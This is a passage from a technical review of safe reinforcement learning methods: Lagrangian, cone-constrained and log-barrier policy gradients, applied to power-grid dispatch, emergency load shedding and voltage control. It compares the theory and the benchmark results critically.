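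Requiring a deterministic policy can also worsen performance, because the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random. In the dispatch example, choosing cheap dispatch every day exceeds the budget, so a deterministic operator must choose expensive dispatch every day, which saves nothing. The random policy saves \$5,000 a day. The duality gap is also \$5,000, so there is no deterministic saddle point. C-PG's guarantee for deterministic policies assumes one exists, so it does not cover this case.

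Such losses are often avoidable. If the operator can choose a dispatch halfway between the two, with half the saving and half the overloads, randomness has no advantage. Adding the date to the state would also avoid the loss, since a deterministic policy could then use the cheap dispatch every other day. Most grid and rail controls, such as generator outputs and braking forces, are continuous, so the loss is probably small for them. It may be larger for on-off decisions such as starting a generator or opening a line.

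### Improving reward and safety together

Lagrangian methods take a weighted sum of two gradients. When the gradients conflict, the combined step can improve one objective at the expense of the other. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) present cone-constrained policy optimisation (CCPO), which removes the conflict before combining the gradients.

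Let $g_r$ be the direction that increases the return fastest and $g_s$ the direction that reduces risk fastest. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, CCPO removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_r^+ = g_r - \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s, \qquad g_s^+ = g_s - \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 1)$. Their plain sum is $(0, 1)$, which reduces risk but does not improve the return. The projected directions are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$, and any sum of the two with positive weights improves both objectives. CCPO weights them so that both contribute equally, which gives about $(0.29, 0.71)$.

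The risk measure also differs from a CMDP cost. It is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each state, and it is zero exactly when the state is persistently feasible under the current policy, meaning that the policy will stay within the limits from that state onwards. In its simplest form it equals $\gamma^n$ if the first violation is $n$ steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash ten steps ahead already counts as 0.90, which warns the program while there is still time to brake. The measure needs neither a budget nor a multiplier, so the Slater condition is not needed.

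Hao and colleagues prove that when the gradients of the return and the risk conflict but are not exact opposites, a sufficiently small step strictly increases the return and strictly lowers the average risk over the starting states. The permitted step size depends on how curved the two objectives are, but not on how sharply their gradients conflict. If the risk also satisfies a gradient-domination condition, it gets close to its lowest achievable level after finitely many updates and stays there.

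Both theorems require exact gradients. The working algorithm estimates them from episodes, and Hao and colleagues assume only that the estimates become accurate as the errors vanish, without saying how many episodes that takes. The guarantee is also only that risk falls, so a policy that crashes often at the start can keep crashing, though less often, even if every update satisfies the theorem.

The first test of CCPO was emergency braking. The state is the distance to an obstacle and the vehicle's speed, the action is how hard to brake, and the cost to minimise combines braking effort, jerky changes and remaining speed. After 1,600 updates, CCPO stopped in time from all 15 starting states tested, and its cost averaged 1.05% above the true optimum. CPO also stopped in time, but its cost was 39.44% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods failed from at least one starting state.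 In an additional test, CCPO's cost was on average 1.42% above the optimum, and 4.90% above it in the worst case.

The problem has the same structure as stopping a train before a signal, and the 1.05% is meaningful because the optimum is known. But the vehicle model is exact and leaves out track gradients, wet rails and brake delay. The 15 starting states also don't rule out a failure from a state between them.

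On four simulated robot navigation tasks, CCPO's violation rate near the end of training ranged from 0.3% to 4.9% of episodes, compared with 4.8% to 50.2% for CPO and 3.3% to 48.5% for PPO-Lagrangian. The comparison probably favors CCPO, because the other two methods are designed to meet an average budget, not to go below it. On the task with the hardest trade-off between safety and return, a simulated racing car, CCPO had the lowest violation rate of all the methods but a return of 13.9, compared with CPO's 17.7.

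## Barrier methods, from learning inside the limits to emergency load shedding

Barrier methods increase the penalty while a policy is still within its limits, so that training can stay inside them throughout, whereas primal-dual methods increase it after the policy has exceeded a limit. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed the barrier approach for tuning a machine or robot while it runs, when the exact limits are unknown and every measurement is noisy. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, proved that it can solve CMDPs.

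### A price set by the remaining budget

Write $m_i = b_i - J_{c_i}(\pi_\theta)$ for the margin, the part of the $i$-th budget that the policy leaves unused. The log-barrier policy gradient maximises a surrogate objective,

$$B(\theta) = J_r(\theta) + \mu \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log m_i(\theta),$$

where $\mu > 0$ sets the strength of the barrier. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a margin approaches zero, so close enough to the budget the penalty outweighs any possible gain in reward. The gradient is

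$$\nabla B = \nabla J_r - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\mu}{m_i}\, \nabla J_{c_i}.$$

A primal-dual update has the same form, with a Lagrange multiplier in place of $\mu/m_i$. In the barrier update, the weight $\mu/m_i$ doubles whenever the margin halves, and there is no separate multiplier that can lag behind the policy.

In the dispatch example, with a budget of one overload a day and a probability $x$ of cheap dispatch, the margin is $1 - 2x$. With $\mu = 1$ and money in thousands of dollars, the gradient is $10 - 2/(1-2x)$.

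| Probability of cheap dispatch | Overloads per day | Margin | Price | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | −10 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 50 | −90 |

The policy settles at 0.4, where the barrier's marginal penalty is 5, the correct multiplier. It leaves a fifth of the budget unused and saves \$4,000 a day instead of the \$5,000 the budget allows. With $\mu = 0.1$ it would settle at 0.49 and save \$4,900, but the barrier would take effect only very close to the budget, where a small error in estimating the margin matters much more.

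A steep gradient doesn't keep the policy inside by itself. Starting from $x = 0$ with a fixed step size of 0.07, the first update moves to $x = 0.56$. That policy causes 1.12 overloads a day, and the logarithm of its margin doesn't exist. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore recalculate the step size at every update, following Usmanova and colleagues:

$$\eta_t = \min\left\{ \frac{1}{\hat M_t},\;\; \min_i \frac{\underline{m}_i}{\sqrt{M\,\underline{m}_i} + 2\bar\beta_i} \cdot \frac{1}{\|\hat g_t\|} \right\}.$$

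Here $\hat g_t$ is the estimated barrier gradient, $\underline{m}_i$ is a deliberately low estimate of the margin, and $\bar\beta_i$ is a deliberately high estimate of how fast the margin changes in the direction of the step. $M$ bounds the curvature of the return and the costs, and $\hat M_t$ bounds the curvature of the barrier objective near the current policy. The first term keeps the step short enough for the barrier objective to rise, and the second prevents any update from reducing a margin by more than half.

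With exact values in the dispatch example, this rule takes the policy from no overloads to 0.5 a day, then 0.59, then 0.65. After 19 updates, the gradient has fallen below $\mu/2$ and the rule stops at 0.79 overloads a day. The primal-dual method kept swinging between 0.6 and 1.4 in the same example.

### The safe-exploration theorem

Ni and Kamgarpour say that an algorithm explores safely if every policy it produces during training satisfies every expected-cost constraint. Their theorem needs a known starting policy with a positive margin on each budget, and action probabilities that change smoothly with the parameters. It also needs an escape direction. Wherever some margins are nearly used up, there must be a change of parameters that increases all of them at once, at a rate of at least $\ell$. If $\mu$ is small enough, the step size follows the rule above and each update uses enough episodes,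 then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(m_i(\theta_t) \ge c\mu \text{ for every constraint } i \text{ and update } t\big) \ge 1 - kT\delta,$$

where $T$ is the number of updates, $\delta$ is a chosen failure probability and $c$ is a positive constant. The number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so a very small $\delta$ costs little. The guarantee of Mestres and colleagues allows a small excess over the limit, but this one allows none.

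The constant $c$ shrinks quickly as constraints are added. From the formula, it is at most 0.11 for one constraint, 1/8,000 for three, and less than $10^{-17}$ for ten. These are worst-case figures, and a real training run may keep far larger margins, but they make the theorem hard to apply to a grid with a separate budget for each of hundreds of lines.

The escape-direction assumption rules out safe regions that narrow to a point. Ni and Kamgarpour give an example with two constraints, $y^3 + x \ge 0$ and $y^3 - 2x \ge 0$, and an objective that pulls $y$ towards zero. Increasing $x$ adds margin to the first constraint but removes it from the second, and the range of $x$ that satisfies both shrinks to a single point at $y = 0$. With $\mu = 0.01$, the barrier solution leaves a margin of only 0.00016 on the tighter constraint. A grid could behave similarly if lowering the voltage at one bus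 to respect its upper limit pushed another bus towards its lower limit. They consider the assumption trivially satisfied when there is only one constraint.

#### What staying inside costs

To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the method needs about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ sampled episodes, the same rate as C-PG in the worst case. It makes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates, with about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes each. Each update needs this many episodes because the margin is in the denominator of the gradient. Near the boundary, the barrier multiplies an error in the margin by roughly $1/\mu$, so the method must estimate the margin to within about $\mu^2$, and sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes.

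Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with a primal-dual method that needs $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes but guarantees only that violations average to zero over training. They attribute the extra factor of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ to safe exploration, but leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid it. The constants are also enormous, because even with the steepest possible escape direction, the bound contains a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-10}$, which is $10^{20}$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

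The theorem needs two more assumptions to guarantee a near-optimal policy, though not to guarantee safety. The policy must stay random enough to keep exploring, and the policy class must be rich enough to represent good behaviour. Softmax policies, a standard choice for discrete actions, stop meeting the first assumption as they become deterministic. That could be a problem for decisions such as opening a line, where an operator would probably want a deterministic policy.

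In a small gridworld, where a program moves between squares, the method stayed within its constraints without step-size tuning. A barrier method with a fixed step and a primal-dual method also did so, but only after Ni and Kamgarpour tuned the step sizes by hand. On a live system, failed tuning attempts could break the limits.

#### Policies that exist only to estimate a gradient

Some algorithms estimate a gradient by slightly changing the parameters and running the changed policy. Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem does not cover these changed policies. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to them. The paper studies language models, where the program learns from people's yes-or-no judgements instead of measured rewards, but the safety argument is similar. If every main policy has a margin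 of at least $c\mu$ and the changes are small enough, every changed policy has a margin of at least $c\mu/2$.

The test used a synthetic CMDP with six states and three constraints, with 2,000 updates and ten random seeds. Neither the main policies nor the extra ones broke a constraint. With the same data, between 66.6% and 68.9% of a primal-dual method's main policies broke at least one, depending on the noise level. The primal-dual method came closer to the best possible reward, partly because it was outside the limits so often.

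The method needs about $\varepsilon^{-6} + d^3\varepsilon^{-5}$ episodes for a policy with $d$ parameters. For a network with 10,000 parameters, $d^3$ is a trillion, so the second term dominates at any realistic accuracy, although Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading term does not depend on $d$. Their language-model experiment trained only eight parameters.

### Single days and zero budgets

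The barrier applies to a policy's average cost, so the theorem does not limit the cost of any one episode. The earlier policy, with ten overloaded half-hours on one day in ten, averages one a day. Under a budget of 1.2 it has a margin of 0.2, so it would meet the theorem's limit at every stage of training. A bad day raises the estimated average a little, but it does not send the logarithm to minus infinity.

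The program also has to run those days to measure the margin. Ignoring constants, each update requires 10,000 episodes when $\mu = 0.1$. On a real grid with one episode a day, a single update would take about 27 years, and overloads could occur throughout.

Setting the budget to zero does not turn this into a hard constraint. If the cost counts overloads, no policy has a positive margin, so the logarithm is undefined and training can't start.

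A tiny positive budget makes the barrier usable again but greatly increases the number of samples required. The theorem requires $\mu$ to be no larger than the starting policy's margin, which can't exceed the budget. Reducing the budget from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore lowers the largest allowed $\mu$ by a factor of 100, which multiplies the required episodes per update by 100 million.

### Why voltage can stay low after a fault

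Emergency voltage control needs a limit that holds at every instant. When a short circuit hits a transmission line, nearby voltage collapses until protection equipment clears the fault, usually within a fraction of a second. Voltage should then recover almost immediately, but in a fault-induced delayed voltage recovery it stays low for several seconds. Utilities in the western United States worried that such delays could set off cascading blackouts, and an initiative described by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory confirmed that stalled home air conditioners cause the delays.

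The compressor motor in an air conditioner has so little inertia that it slows down within tenths of a second when voltage drops. In a simulation in *Reactive Power and Load Transient* (Undrill, 2015), the motor stalled, did not restart, and drew five times its normal current. Stalled motors also draw more reactive power, which sustains magnetic fields and which grids need to hold voltage up. This keeps the local voltage low, which *Commercial Building Motor Protection Response Report* (James and Kueck, 2015) describes as a vicious circle.

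Operators can break the circle by cutting off some customers, which is called load shedding. Relays usually disconnect a fixed amount of load if voltage stays below a threshold for a set time. They act quickly but don't coordinate between substations, so they can disconnect more customers than necessary. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Load Shedding for Emergency Voltage Control*, note that such events usually last 5 to 30 seconds and a controller has less than half a second for each decision. A trained network can meet that deadline, but methods that solve an optimisation problem during the emergency have difficulty meeting it on large grids.

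In the study, the recovery limit rises with time. Voltage must return to at least 0.8 of its nominal value within 0.33 seconds of the fault clearing, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds, and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. A voltage of 0.85 is therefore acceptable 0.4 seconds after the fault clears but a violation at 0.6 seconds.

### Two designs for the 39-bus grid

A group at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried two ways to make a controller respect this limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) put a Lagrange multiplier on a safety function. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) added a barrier term to the reward instead.

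Both used the IEEE 39-bus grid, a standard test network with ten generators. At each step, the controller could shed up to 20% of the initial load at each of buses 4, 7 and 18. It observed the voltages at those buses and at bus 8, and the fraction of load still connected at the three buses it controlled. The basic reward subtracted points for voltage below the recovery limit and for load shed. It also gave −1,000 for each step at which a voltage was still below 0.95 more than four seconds after the fault cleared.

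Both designs trained the policy by augmented random search, using Huang and colleagues' parallel version. The program makes a small random change to all the network's weights, tests both the change and its opposite on the training faults, and compares the average scores. It repeats this for many random changes, keeps those with the best scores, and moves the weights in the better direction of each. This estimates the slope from differences in score, so neither design needed an analytic policy gradient, which uses the derivative of the log-probability of each action.

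Huang and colleagues chose random search because it has few settings to tune and can run many grid simulations in parallel. Running them in parallel sped up training 136-fold on a 300-bus grid. They also found that random search produced better controllers than PPO in less training time.

#### A multiplier that doubles or halves

The 2020 design defines a function $f$ that is positive when every voltage is between the recovery limit and 1.5 times nominal. More than 1.5 seconds after the fault clears, it is

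$$f = 0.275^2 - \max_i\,(V_i - 1.225)^2,$$

where $V_i$ is the voltage at bus $i$ as a fraction of nominal. Training maximises the average of $r + \lambda f$. Vu and colleagues derive a gradient update for $\lambda$, but the algorithm they present uses a simpler rule. It doubles $\lambda$ if any training run in the current iteration broke the limit, and halves it otherwise.

This multiplier can never settle, because every iteration changes it by a factor of two. If one of the training faults is too severe for any policy to handle, the multiplier keeps doubling. A single violation triggers the check, but the constraint behind it is an average, so a good step can offset a bad one. One step with the worst bus at 1.0 makes up for more than four steps at 0.94.

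The function also peaks at 1.225 times nominal voltage, far above what any operator wants. Shedding load tends to raise voltage, so a large multiplier could lead the controller to shed more load than the recovery limit requires.

#### A barrier with two sides

The 2021 design changes the reward at each step to

$$R = r - c_4 \sum_i \frac{1}{(V_i - V_{\min})^2},$$

where $V_{\min}$ is the floor at that moment and $c_4$ is a fixed weight. The penalty becomes infinite if any voltage equals the floor exactly. For a single bus, with the floor at 0.95, the two designs compare as follows.

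| Voltage | Limit met? | Safety function (higher is better) | Barrier penalty before weighting (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | yes | 0.025 | 400 |
| 0.96 | yes | 0.005 | 10,000 |
| 0.94 | no | −0.006 | 10,000 |
| 0.90 | no | −0.030 | 400 |
| 0.70 | no | −0.200 | 16 |

Because the formula squares the distance, the barrier penalises voltages just below the floor as heavily as voltages just above it, and the penalty shrinks as voltage falls further. A bus at 0.70 gets a smaller barrier penalty than a healthy bus at 1.00. Once a voltage is below the floor, the barrier term rewards the controller for letting it fall further, and only the basic reward favours raising it.

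Vu and colleagues argue that voltages will almost surely not violate the limit, even during training, because the search keeps the expected reward from falling to minus infinity, and crossing the floor would make the barrier infinite. But the simulation advances in steps, so voltage can drop from 0.96 to 0.94 without ever equalling the floor of 0.95, and the penalty is finite at both steps. The floor also jumps. When it rises from 0.7 to 0.8, a voltage of 0.75 becomes unacceptable, yet the penalty is 400 before and after. Training also starts from small random weights, with no check that the first policy is safe.

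A penalty that was infinite everywhere below the floor would fix the argument, since any policy with a finite average would then break the limit with probability zero. But a policy that narrowly fails and one that blacks out the region would both score minus infinity, so the search would have no basis for preferring the first. The search would therefore need to start from a safe policy, as it does with the log barrier.

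The two kinds of barrier therefore have opposite strengths. The log barrier has a theorem for every training policy, but it protects only an average over many episodes. The barrier in the reward acts on the voltage of each bus at each step, which is the quantity that matters in an emergency, but it has no valid guarantee. It works as a penalty whose weight $c_4$ an engineer has to choose. (Neither is a control barrier function, which uses a model of the system to restrict each action.)

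#### The faults and the results

Both designs trained on nine scenarios, each pairing a fault at bus 4, 15 or 21 with a duration of 0, 0.15 or 0.28 seconds. The three scenarios with a duration of zero had no fault, so the designs trained on only six faults.

The main test was a 0.15-second fault at bus 4, which was also one of the training scenarios. With ordinary random search, voltages at buses 7, 8 and 18 failed to reach 0.9 within half a second, and those at buses 8 and 18 failed to reach 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. With either safe design, voltages at all four observed buses recovered in time.

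The test on an unseen fault moved the 0.15-second short circuit to bus 7. Both safe designs again met the recovery limit better than ordinary random search did. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, at a bus where the controller could measure voltage and shed load. By the formula for clean trials, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% on other unseen faults.

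*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) later presented the two designs together and added a comparison with relays. After a 0.08-second fault at bus 3, voltage at bus 4 recovered under ordinary random search but not under the relays. This supports learned load shedding in general, but the comparison did not include the safe designs.

None of the three papers reports how much load the controllers shed. This is a serious gap because a controller can often restore voltage by disconnecting more customers. The safe designs restored voltage faster than ordinary random search, but the results don't show whether they did so by shedding load more effectively or by shedding more of it.

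### Later work on load shedding

Du, Huang and Huang (2022) later addressed unnecessary shedding actions more directly, with a trainable mask that rules them out. They trained their controller for a 300-bus grid with an evolutionary strategy, another method that needs no derivatives, and added a way for the policy to adapt to unfamiliar faults.

Bi, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Make Safe Decisions in Power System*, returned to the 39-bus grid and measured both violations and load shed. They trained a neural network to estimate how far a proposed action would leave the grid from instability. If the estimated margin was too small, the program adjusted the action until it was large enough. In 100 scenarios unseen in training, this reduced violations from 26 to 6 but increased load shed by 17% on average. The correction took about a tenth of a millisecond.

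The test was much larger than those of Vu and colleagues but easier in some ways. Bi and colleagues train a separate controller for each fault location, so the new scenarios varied the load but not the fault location. Their reward treats a case as failed if some voltage is still at or below 0.8 ten seconds later, which is far more lenient than requiring 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. They say their correction has theoretical security assurances, but these depend on the accuracy of the estimated margin. They attribute the six remaining violations to rare cases where the network was wrong.

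In a further comparison, a typical scheme that sheds load in several rounds had 38 violations, while Bi and colleagues' method and two other safe learning methods had none. One of those two, conservative safety critics, shed more than four times as much load as Bi and colleagues' method.

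## Lagrangian policy gradients tested on simulated power grids

Unlike barrier methods, Lagrange multipliers do not need a safe policy to start from, so they are easy to add to an existing algorithm such as PPO. But PPO-Lagrangian has no safety theorem, and the case for using it on a grid rests on experiments. Adding multipliers removed most of the overloads in one large benchmark but made them worse in another.

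### Voltage control on local networks

Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to voltage and reactive-power control, or volt/VAR control, since at least 2012. The controller adjusts the reactive power from solar inverters and similar devices to keep voltages in range and reduce the energy lost in the wires. Early methods could only choose from a list of actions, such as switching a capacitor on or off. Inverters have continuous settings, so researchers moved to actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) together with a network that estimates its future returns (the critic). They usually handled voltage limits by subtracting a penalty from the reward, with a penalty weight they tuned by hand.

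In *Augmented Lagrangian-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Distribution System Volt/VAR Control*, Chen (2024) used a multiplier to set the weight on the cost, which is the total distance by which voltages fall outside the band from 0.95 to 1.05 times nominal. The method builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and adds a small reward for randomness. Chen trained it on 200 days of measured data and tested it on ten other days.

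On a 33-bus network, the Lagrangian policy had power losses of 0.0426 MW and a voltage violation of 0.0003 of nominal. Ordinary SAC with a fixed penalty weight of 5 had losses of 0.0802 MW and a violation of 0.0033. An optimiser with an exact model of the network had losses of 0.0439 MW and no violations. The Lagrangian policy probably had lower losses than the optimiser because it broke the voltage limits slightly. On a 69-bus network, its violation was similar (0.0004), but its losses were 46% above the optimiser's.

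The comparison with fixed penalties is weaker than it looks because Chen tried only two weights. On the 69-bus network, SAC with the smaller weight had larger violations and higher losses. A smaller penalty should at least have reduced losses, so training probably went badly. The printed formulas also have two signs reversed, so they reward the policy for a large squared violation and lower the multiplier while the policy exceeds the constraint limit. The results make sense only if the code has the correct signs.

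Volt/VAR control is also an easier test than transmission grid control. In Chen's networks, the inverter settings at one step have almost no effect on later steps, and a voltage violation does not trip a line and cause further violations.

### A month on the 14-bus grid

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built the *RL2Grid* benchmark with transmission operators, including France's RTE. It runs on Grid2Op, RTE's open-source grid simulator. An episode is a month of operation in five-minute steps, or about 8,000 decisions. If a line stays overloaded for more than two steps, the simulator disconnects it, and its power moves to other lines. The episode ends early if generation cannot meet demand or if part of the grid becomes cut off. The survival rate is the fraction of the month that the grid keeps running.

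The controller can switch equipment or redispatch generators. Switching means disconnecting a line or moving a connection from one busbar to another inside a substation, which reroutes power at almost no cost. Redispatching means changing the generators' output, which is expensive. The 14-bus grid has 209 switching actions, and the easiest version of the task includes only the 50 that kept the grid running longest in simulations.

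The table gives PPO's average survival rate on three of the grids, using the easiest version of each switching task. The two larger grids also have random line failures.

| Controller | 14-bus | 36-bus | 118-bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, switching | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| PPO, switching, with idle rule | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| PPO, switching, with recovery rule | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| PPO, continuous redispatch | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

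The idle rule lets the policy act only when a line reaches 95% of its capacity. The recovery rule also returns the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time, while every line is below that level. Such a simple rule helps so much because it removes most of the decisions the policy would make in a month, each of which is a chance to make a mistake. Without the rule, a policy that makes one fatal switch in 10,000 decisions would cause a blackout in more than half of all months.

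#### Two constraints with different budgets

Marchesini and colleagues wrote two constraints for the benchmark. The load-shedding and islanding constraint has the cost

$$C_{\text{LSI}}(t) = L_t + I_t,$$

where $L_t$ is 1 if generation falls short of demand at step $t$, and $I_t$ is 1 if part of the grid has become an island, cut off from the rest. Both are 0 otherwise. The budget is zero. Since either event ends the episode, the cost of a whole month can never exceed 2, and the constraint amounts to "never black out". That is the right requirement, but it gives the program very little to learn from. It gets at most one warning per episode, at the moment when the grid fails.

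The line-overload constraint has the cost

$$C_{\text{TLO}}(t) = \sum_{\ell} \big(O_{\ell,t} + D_{\ell,t}\big), \qquad \sum_t C_{\text{TLO}}(t) < \tau,$$

where $O_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if line $\ell$ is overloaded and $D_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if the simulator has disconnected it for protection. Planned maintenance does not count. The budget $\tau$ is positive because operators can tolerate brief overloads. In the experiment it appears to have been 50. (The paper's appendix assigns 50 to the islanding constraint and zero to overloads, but no policy could exceed an islanding budget of 50, so the labels are probably swapped.)

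A budget of 50 is tight. Each disconnected line uses 1 unit of the budget per step, so a single line that stays disconnected for a little over four hours uses up the month's budget.

#### What the multipliers did

Marchesini and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian with each constraint on the 14-bus grid, using the 50 switching actions but not redispatch. It had trouble keeping the grid running and still frequently exceeded its budgets. Its overloads during training, measured by severity and duration, were worse than those of the unconstrained controllers.

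They suggest that the constraints made the problem harder to optimise, so the policy never learned to run the grid well. This is plausible, since a controller that cannot keep the grid running will not keep its lines within limits either.

Two features of the set-up may have contributed to this result. First, the discount factor was 0.9, so an overload one hour ahead counts 28% as much as one now, and an overload four hours ahead counts less than 1%. The budget covers a month, but the policy gradient effectively reflects only the next few hours. Second, the line-overload cost stops accumulating when the grid collapses, so if the multiplier is large, an early blackout can score better than a month of operating with overloaded lines. Nobody has tested whether either effect explains the result.

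### A day of generator scheduling on the 118-bus grid

PowerZooJax reports much better results for the same algorithm. In its transmission task, which schedules 54 generators, the policy chooses which units to run and sets a preferred output for each. Overload and reserve violations are measured in megawatts, and the required reserve margin is 5%. Pan and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero on both kinds of violation.

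They compared it with ordinary PPO, which ignored both kinds of violation, and with two simple rules. The merit-order rule switches on the cheapest generators first until their capacity covers demand plus 5%, and it ignores line limits. The all-on rule runs every generator all day. The table gives the percentage of half-hour steps with a violation. Costs and reserve shortfalls are for normal conditions.

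| Controller | Cost per day (£ million) | Reserve shortfall | Overload, normal | Overload, line ratings cut to 85% | Overload, demand up 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.58 | 7.3% | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Merit order | 2.89 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.50 | 0% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All on | 4.34 | 0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Compared with PPO, PPO-Lagrangian reduced overloads from 36% of steps to 6% and eliminated reserve shortfalls, but it more than doubled the daily cost. Much of PPO's saving was unattainable in practice because no operator could run a grid with lines overloaded a third of the time, so merit order is a fairer comparison. PPO-Lagrangian cost 21% more than merit order and had about half as many overloads.

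The all-on rule needs no training and had fewer overloads than PPO-Lagrangian in all three conditions. PPO-Lagrangian was £840,000 a day cheaper but more fragile. When Pan and colleagues tightened the line ratings, PPO-Lagrangian's overload rate rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.5 for the all-on rule. One likely reason is that the policy learned to load some lines almost to their limits, since nothing in its costs rewards spare capacity.

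#### How large the overloads were

PPO-Lagrangian's improvement over PPO is larger than the overload rate suggests, because its overloads were also smaller. Summed over all lines and half hours, the total overload averaged 248 MW a day for PPO and 1.76 MW for PPO-Lagrangian. That is about 15 MW per overloaded half hour for PPO and 0.6 MW for PPO-Lagrangian. On PPO's worst tenth of days, the total overload was more than ten times its mean.

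Overloads of 0.6 MW are small enough that some may be numerical errors in the simulator. At each step, after the policy has chosen its generators, the simulator runs an optimisation to find their lowest-cost outputs within the line limits. The policy's preferences influence this calculation but do not determine its result. Overloads therefore occur when the available generators leave no workable solution, or when the optimiser stops after its fixed 200 iterations with a small error remaining.

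The policy therefore mainly has to keep enough generators running in the right places, while the optimiser handles the lines. This is also why running every generator works so well. PPO learned to run too few generators, and both of its violation rates rose during training as its costs fell.

#### How far to trust the zero

No reserve shortfalls occurred in 250 daily runs, 50 for each of five trained policies. If the runs were independent, the true rate would be below about 1.2% of days. They were not fully independent, because all the test data come from the 90 days from January to March 2026. The policies trained on data from April to December 2025, so the test at least covers a season they had not seen.

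The policy also receives an exact forecast of total demand for the next two hours. Operators hold reserves largely because their forecasts are wrong, so the test leaves out one of the main causes of real shortfalls.

### Tasks where ordinary PPO was safer

PowerZooJax also has two tasks on local distribution networks, and in both of them the Lagrangian version did worse than the ordinary one.

In the first task, one controller manages six flexible loads on a 33-bus network. It can cut their demand or postpone it by up to two hours. The reward is the negative of the energy lost in the wires, and the cost is the number of buses with a voltage outside 0.94 to 1.06 times nominal. Without control, an average of 0.21 buses were out of range per half hour.

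| Controller | Network loss (MWh per day) | Buses out of range per half hour |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.94 | 0.0003 |
| Sauté PPO | 1.94 | 0.0029 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.41 | 0.0173 |
| No control | 2.89 | 0.2067 |

Ordinary PPO had about one violation every two months, while PPO-Lagrangian had almost one a day. PPO did this well without a safety term because the actions that increase the reward here also help meet the limit, so no multiplier was needed to balance the two. Cutting demand reduces the current in the wires, which lowers losses and raises voltages that were too low.

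The reward also makes safety too easy to achieve. It does not penalize unserved demand, so PPO cut about 17 MWh of customers' demand per day to save about 1 MWh of losses. PPO-Lagrangian cut much less demand. It did worse by the benchmark's measures, but customers might prefer its results.

Pan and colleagues say the multiplier did harm because, once violations became rare, there was little information for adjusting it, and the policy settled into cautious behaviour. Sauté PPO gives the policy its remaining budget as an input and otherwise trains like PPO. It uses the same kind of network as PPO-Lagrangian but did almost as well as PPO, so the network probably didn't cause the harm.

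The second task has twelve devices on a 141-bus network, each with its own controller: four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads. Under the normal voltage band, even uncontrolled devices caused no violations. Pan and colleagues then narrowed the band to 0.96–1.04. Ordinary controllers trained with a fixed voltage penalty had violations in 4.9 of the 48 daily steps, and doubling the penalty did not change this. The Lagrangian version had violations in 7.9 steps, compared with 8.7 with no control.

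The Lagrangian controllers had learned to do very little, possibly because all three costs (voltage, line overloads and device use) shared a single multiplier. The device cost penalizes actions such as wasting solar power or pushing a battery against its limits. When all three costs are weighted by the same multiplier, a controller can reduce its total cost by leaving its device alone.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

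Much of the contrast comes from differences between the benchmarks' unconstrained baselines. In PowerZooJax's transmission task, nothing in ordinary PPO's reward discouraged overloads, so almost any pressure towards safety would have helped. RL2Grid's ordinary reward already includes a survival reward and a fixed-weight term for line overloads. Its experiment therefore tests whether multipliers improve on a sensible reward, which is a harder test. Pan and colleagues did not train a transmission policy with a fixed penalty, so their results can't show that the multipliers themselves caused the improvement.

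The tasks also differ in what happens after an overload. In RL2Grid, an overload can disconnect a line, overload its neighbours and end the month-long episode early. PowerZooJax records the excess and continues to the end of the day. It also has an optimiser between the policy and the lines that corrects the flows at every step, which RL2Grid lacks.

Budget size explains less. PPO-Lagrangian did well on the transmission task with two zero budgets, even though a zero budget rules out the Slater condition. In RL2Grid, it failed with a zero budget and with a positive one.

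How the cost measures violations may matter more. In the transmission task, the cost rises with each megawatt of excess, so a policy can lower it by shrinking an overload. RL2Grid assigns the same cost to a line at 101% of its limit as to one at 150%. Across these experiments, the multipliers worked well when costs measured the size of a violation, as in the transmission task and Chen's voltage control, and badly when costs mostly counted violations, as in RL2Grid and PowerZooJax's two distribution tasks. The experiments differ in many other ways, so the cost measure may not explain this pattern, but that would be easy to test by changing only the cost.

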